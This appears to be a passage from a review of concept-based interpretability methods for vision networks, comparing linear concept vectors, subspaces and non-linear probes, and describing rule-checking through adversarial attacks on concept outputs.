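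In a network's last hidden layer, each subspace's contribution to a class score is easy to calculate. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 2) and the class weights are (1, 2, −1). If one concept spans the first two filters and another is the third filter, the first contributes $3+2=5$ and the second contributes $-2$, giving a class score of 3 before any bias.

Vielhaben and colleagues needed significantly fewer multi-dimensional concepts than single directions to account for a given share of the network's predictions. Some of that reduction is automatic, because a five-dimensional concept can cover more than a single direction can. A fairer comparison would keep the total number of dimensions equal.

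They also explain that they stop at flat subspaces because the network only computes weighted sums after the last hidden layer, so it cannot use a curved boundary there. If only a curved boundary isolates "striped" in that layer, the final step cannot treat "striped" as a single feature. Crabbé and van der Schaar correlated their scores in this same layer.

Chormai and colleagues choose subspaces by their contribution to the network's answer, so their method avoids structure that the answer doesn't depend on. For example, if two filters have activations of (3, 4) and the answer changes with them at rates of (1, 0), the second filter contributes nothing, even though it is more active.

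*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) builds sub-concepts into the network itself. It gives sub-concepts such as "contains apples" and "contains pears" their own vectors and combines them into a vector for the broader concept. A smooth version of the maximum makes the broader concept likely whenever one of its sub-concepts is. Such a model has to learn this structure in training, so it cannot show how an ordinary network represents fruit.

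### Finding a concept or learning it

A more flexible classifier usually detects a concept better, but it may have learned the concept from the labels instead of finding it in the network. For example, a network could sort handwritten digits into ten tight clusters without representing loops at all. A classifier with curved boundaries could then learn from labels that the clusters for 0, 6, 8 and 9 have loops. It could learn an arbitrary group such as 1, 2, 5 and 8 just as easily.

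Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts with clear links to the classes, so this explanation could plausibly apply to their results. They shuffled labels among individual images to check that their classifiers beat chance, but this breaks up the clusters, so it does not rule the explanation out. Training the classifier on arbitrary groups of classes would be a better control. Linear vectors need the same control in layers with many filters.

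*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) acknowledges that an unrestricted probe can succeed through its own power, but points out that linear probes miss some real structure, for example when probing for syntax in language models. It proposes allowing flexible probes only if they remain valid when an equivalent network arranges its activations differently. Concept activation regions partly meet this requirement, because their explanations don't change when all the activations are rotated or shifted.

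How much flexibility helps depends on the network and the amount of training data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compared linear probes with small two-layer networks on an image set called FSprites. The probes saw different shares of the possible combinations of image properties:

| Network | Linear, 25% seen | Two-layer, 25% seen | Linear, 93% seen | Two-layer, 93% seen |
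|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, trained with DINO | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ViT-Large, trained with DINO | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| ViT-Large, trained with CLIP | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Non-linear probes gained most in the networks trained with DINO, a method for training without labels, and they gained more when trained on more combinations. This could mean that the probes learned more of the task themselves, or that curved structure in the network takes more examples to find.

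Other recent results favour linear vectors. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP, using one vector to represent each whole image. The best linear methods separated concepts about as well as two non-linear classifiers, with no significant difference on celebrity photographs or skin lesions. Those networks and training sets were larger than most of Crabbé and van der Schaar's, which may explain the different outcome. The test covered only classification, so it doesn't show whether one direction is enough to outline an object.

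Of the methods in SwordBench, a linear support vector machine separated concepts best. But removing the direction it found still affected the network's performance on images without the concept, often more than removing a direction from a sparse autoencoder did.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect linear structure, arguing that models need it to handle new combinations of familiar concepts. If a model represents a red square as the sum of a "red" vector and a perpendicular "square" vector, a probe for "red" also works on a red star, even if no red star appeared in training. The argument applies only to models that handle such combinations well, and not every network does.

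### Checking rules between concepts

Single vectors remain popular because they are easy to attach to a trained network. *CE-FAM* (2025) still represents a concept as a weighted combination of activation maps, and gets its concept information from a model that relates images to text. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses concept vectors to build logical explanations of a model's behaviour from sets of concepts. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) looks for biological concepts in networks trained only to tell individual animals apart, and changes activations along the concept directions to test whether the networks use those concepts.

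Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose using concept vectors to test whether a vision system follows rules such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". They attach a linear output for each concept to a suitable layer and combine the outputs using fuzzy logic, which allows truth values between 0 and 1. One version gives the rule the truth value

$$1-r\,o\,(1-s)$$

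where $r$, $o$ and $s$ are the outputs for "red", "octagonal" and "stop sign". With outputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the value is $1-0.72\times0.7\approx0.50$. A program then searches for the smallest change to the image that breaks the rule.

An ordinary attack on a stop sign succeeds whenever the network no longer recognises the sign. An attack on the rule that a red octagon is a stop sign succeeds only if the network also still detects red and an octagon, so Dankworth and Schwalbe can prove that it can succeed in no more ways than the ordinary attack. Attacks on other rules can find errors that an ordinary attack would miss, such as an image that the network still calls a stop sign although its octagon output has dropped. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect retraining on such images to make networks more robust, but they report no experiments.

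A rule can be broken even when the network's reasoning is sound. The altered pixels may have caused an error only in the attached octagon output, which the network never uses. If distant signs need a different vector from near ones, using a single "octagonal" vector could also make the rule appear broken for a distant sign that the network handles correctly.
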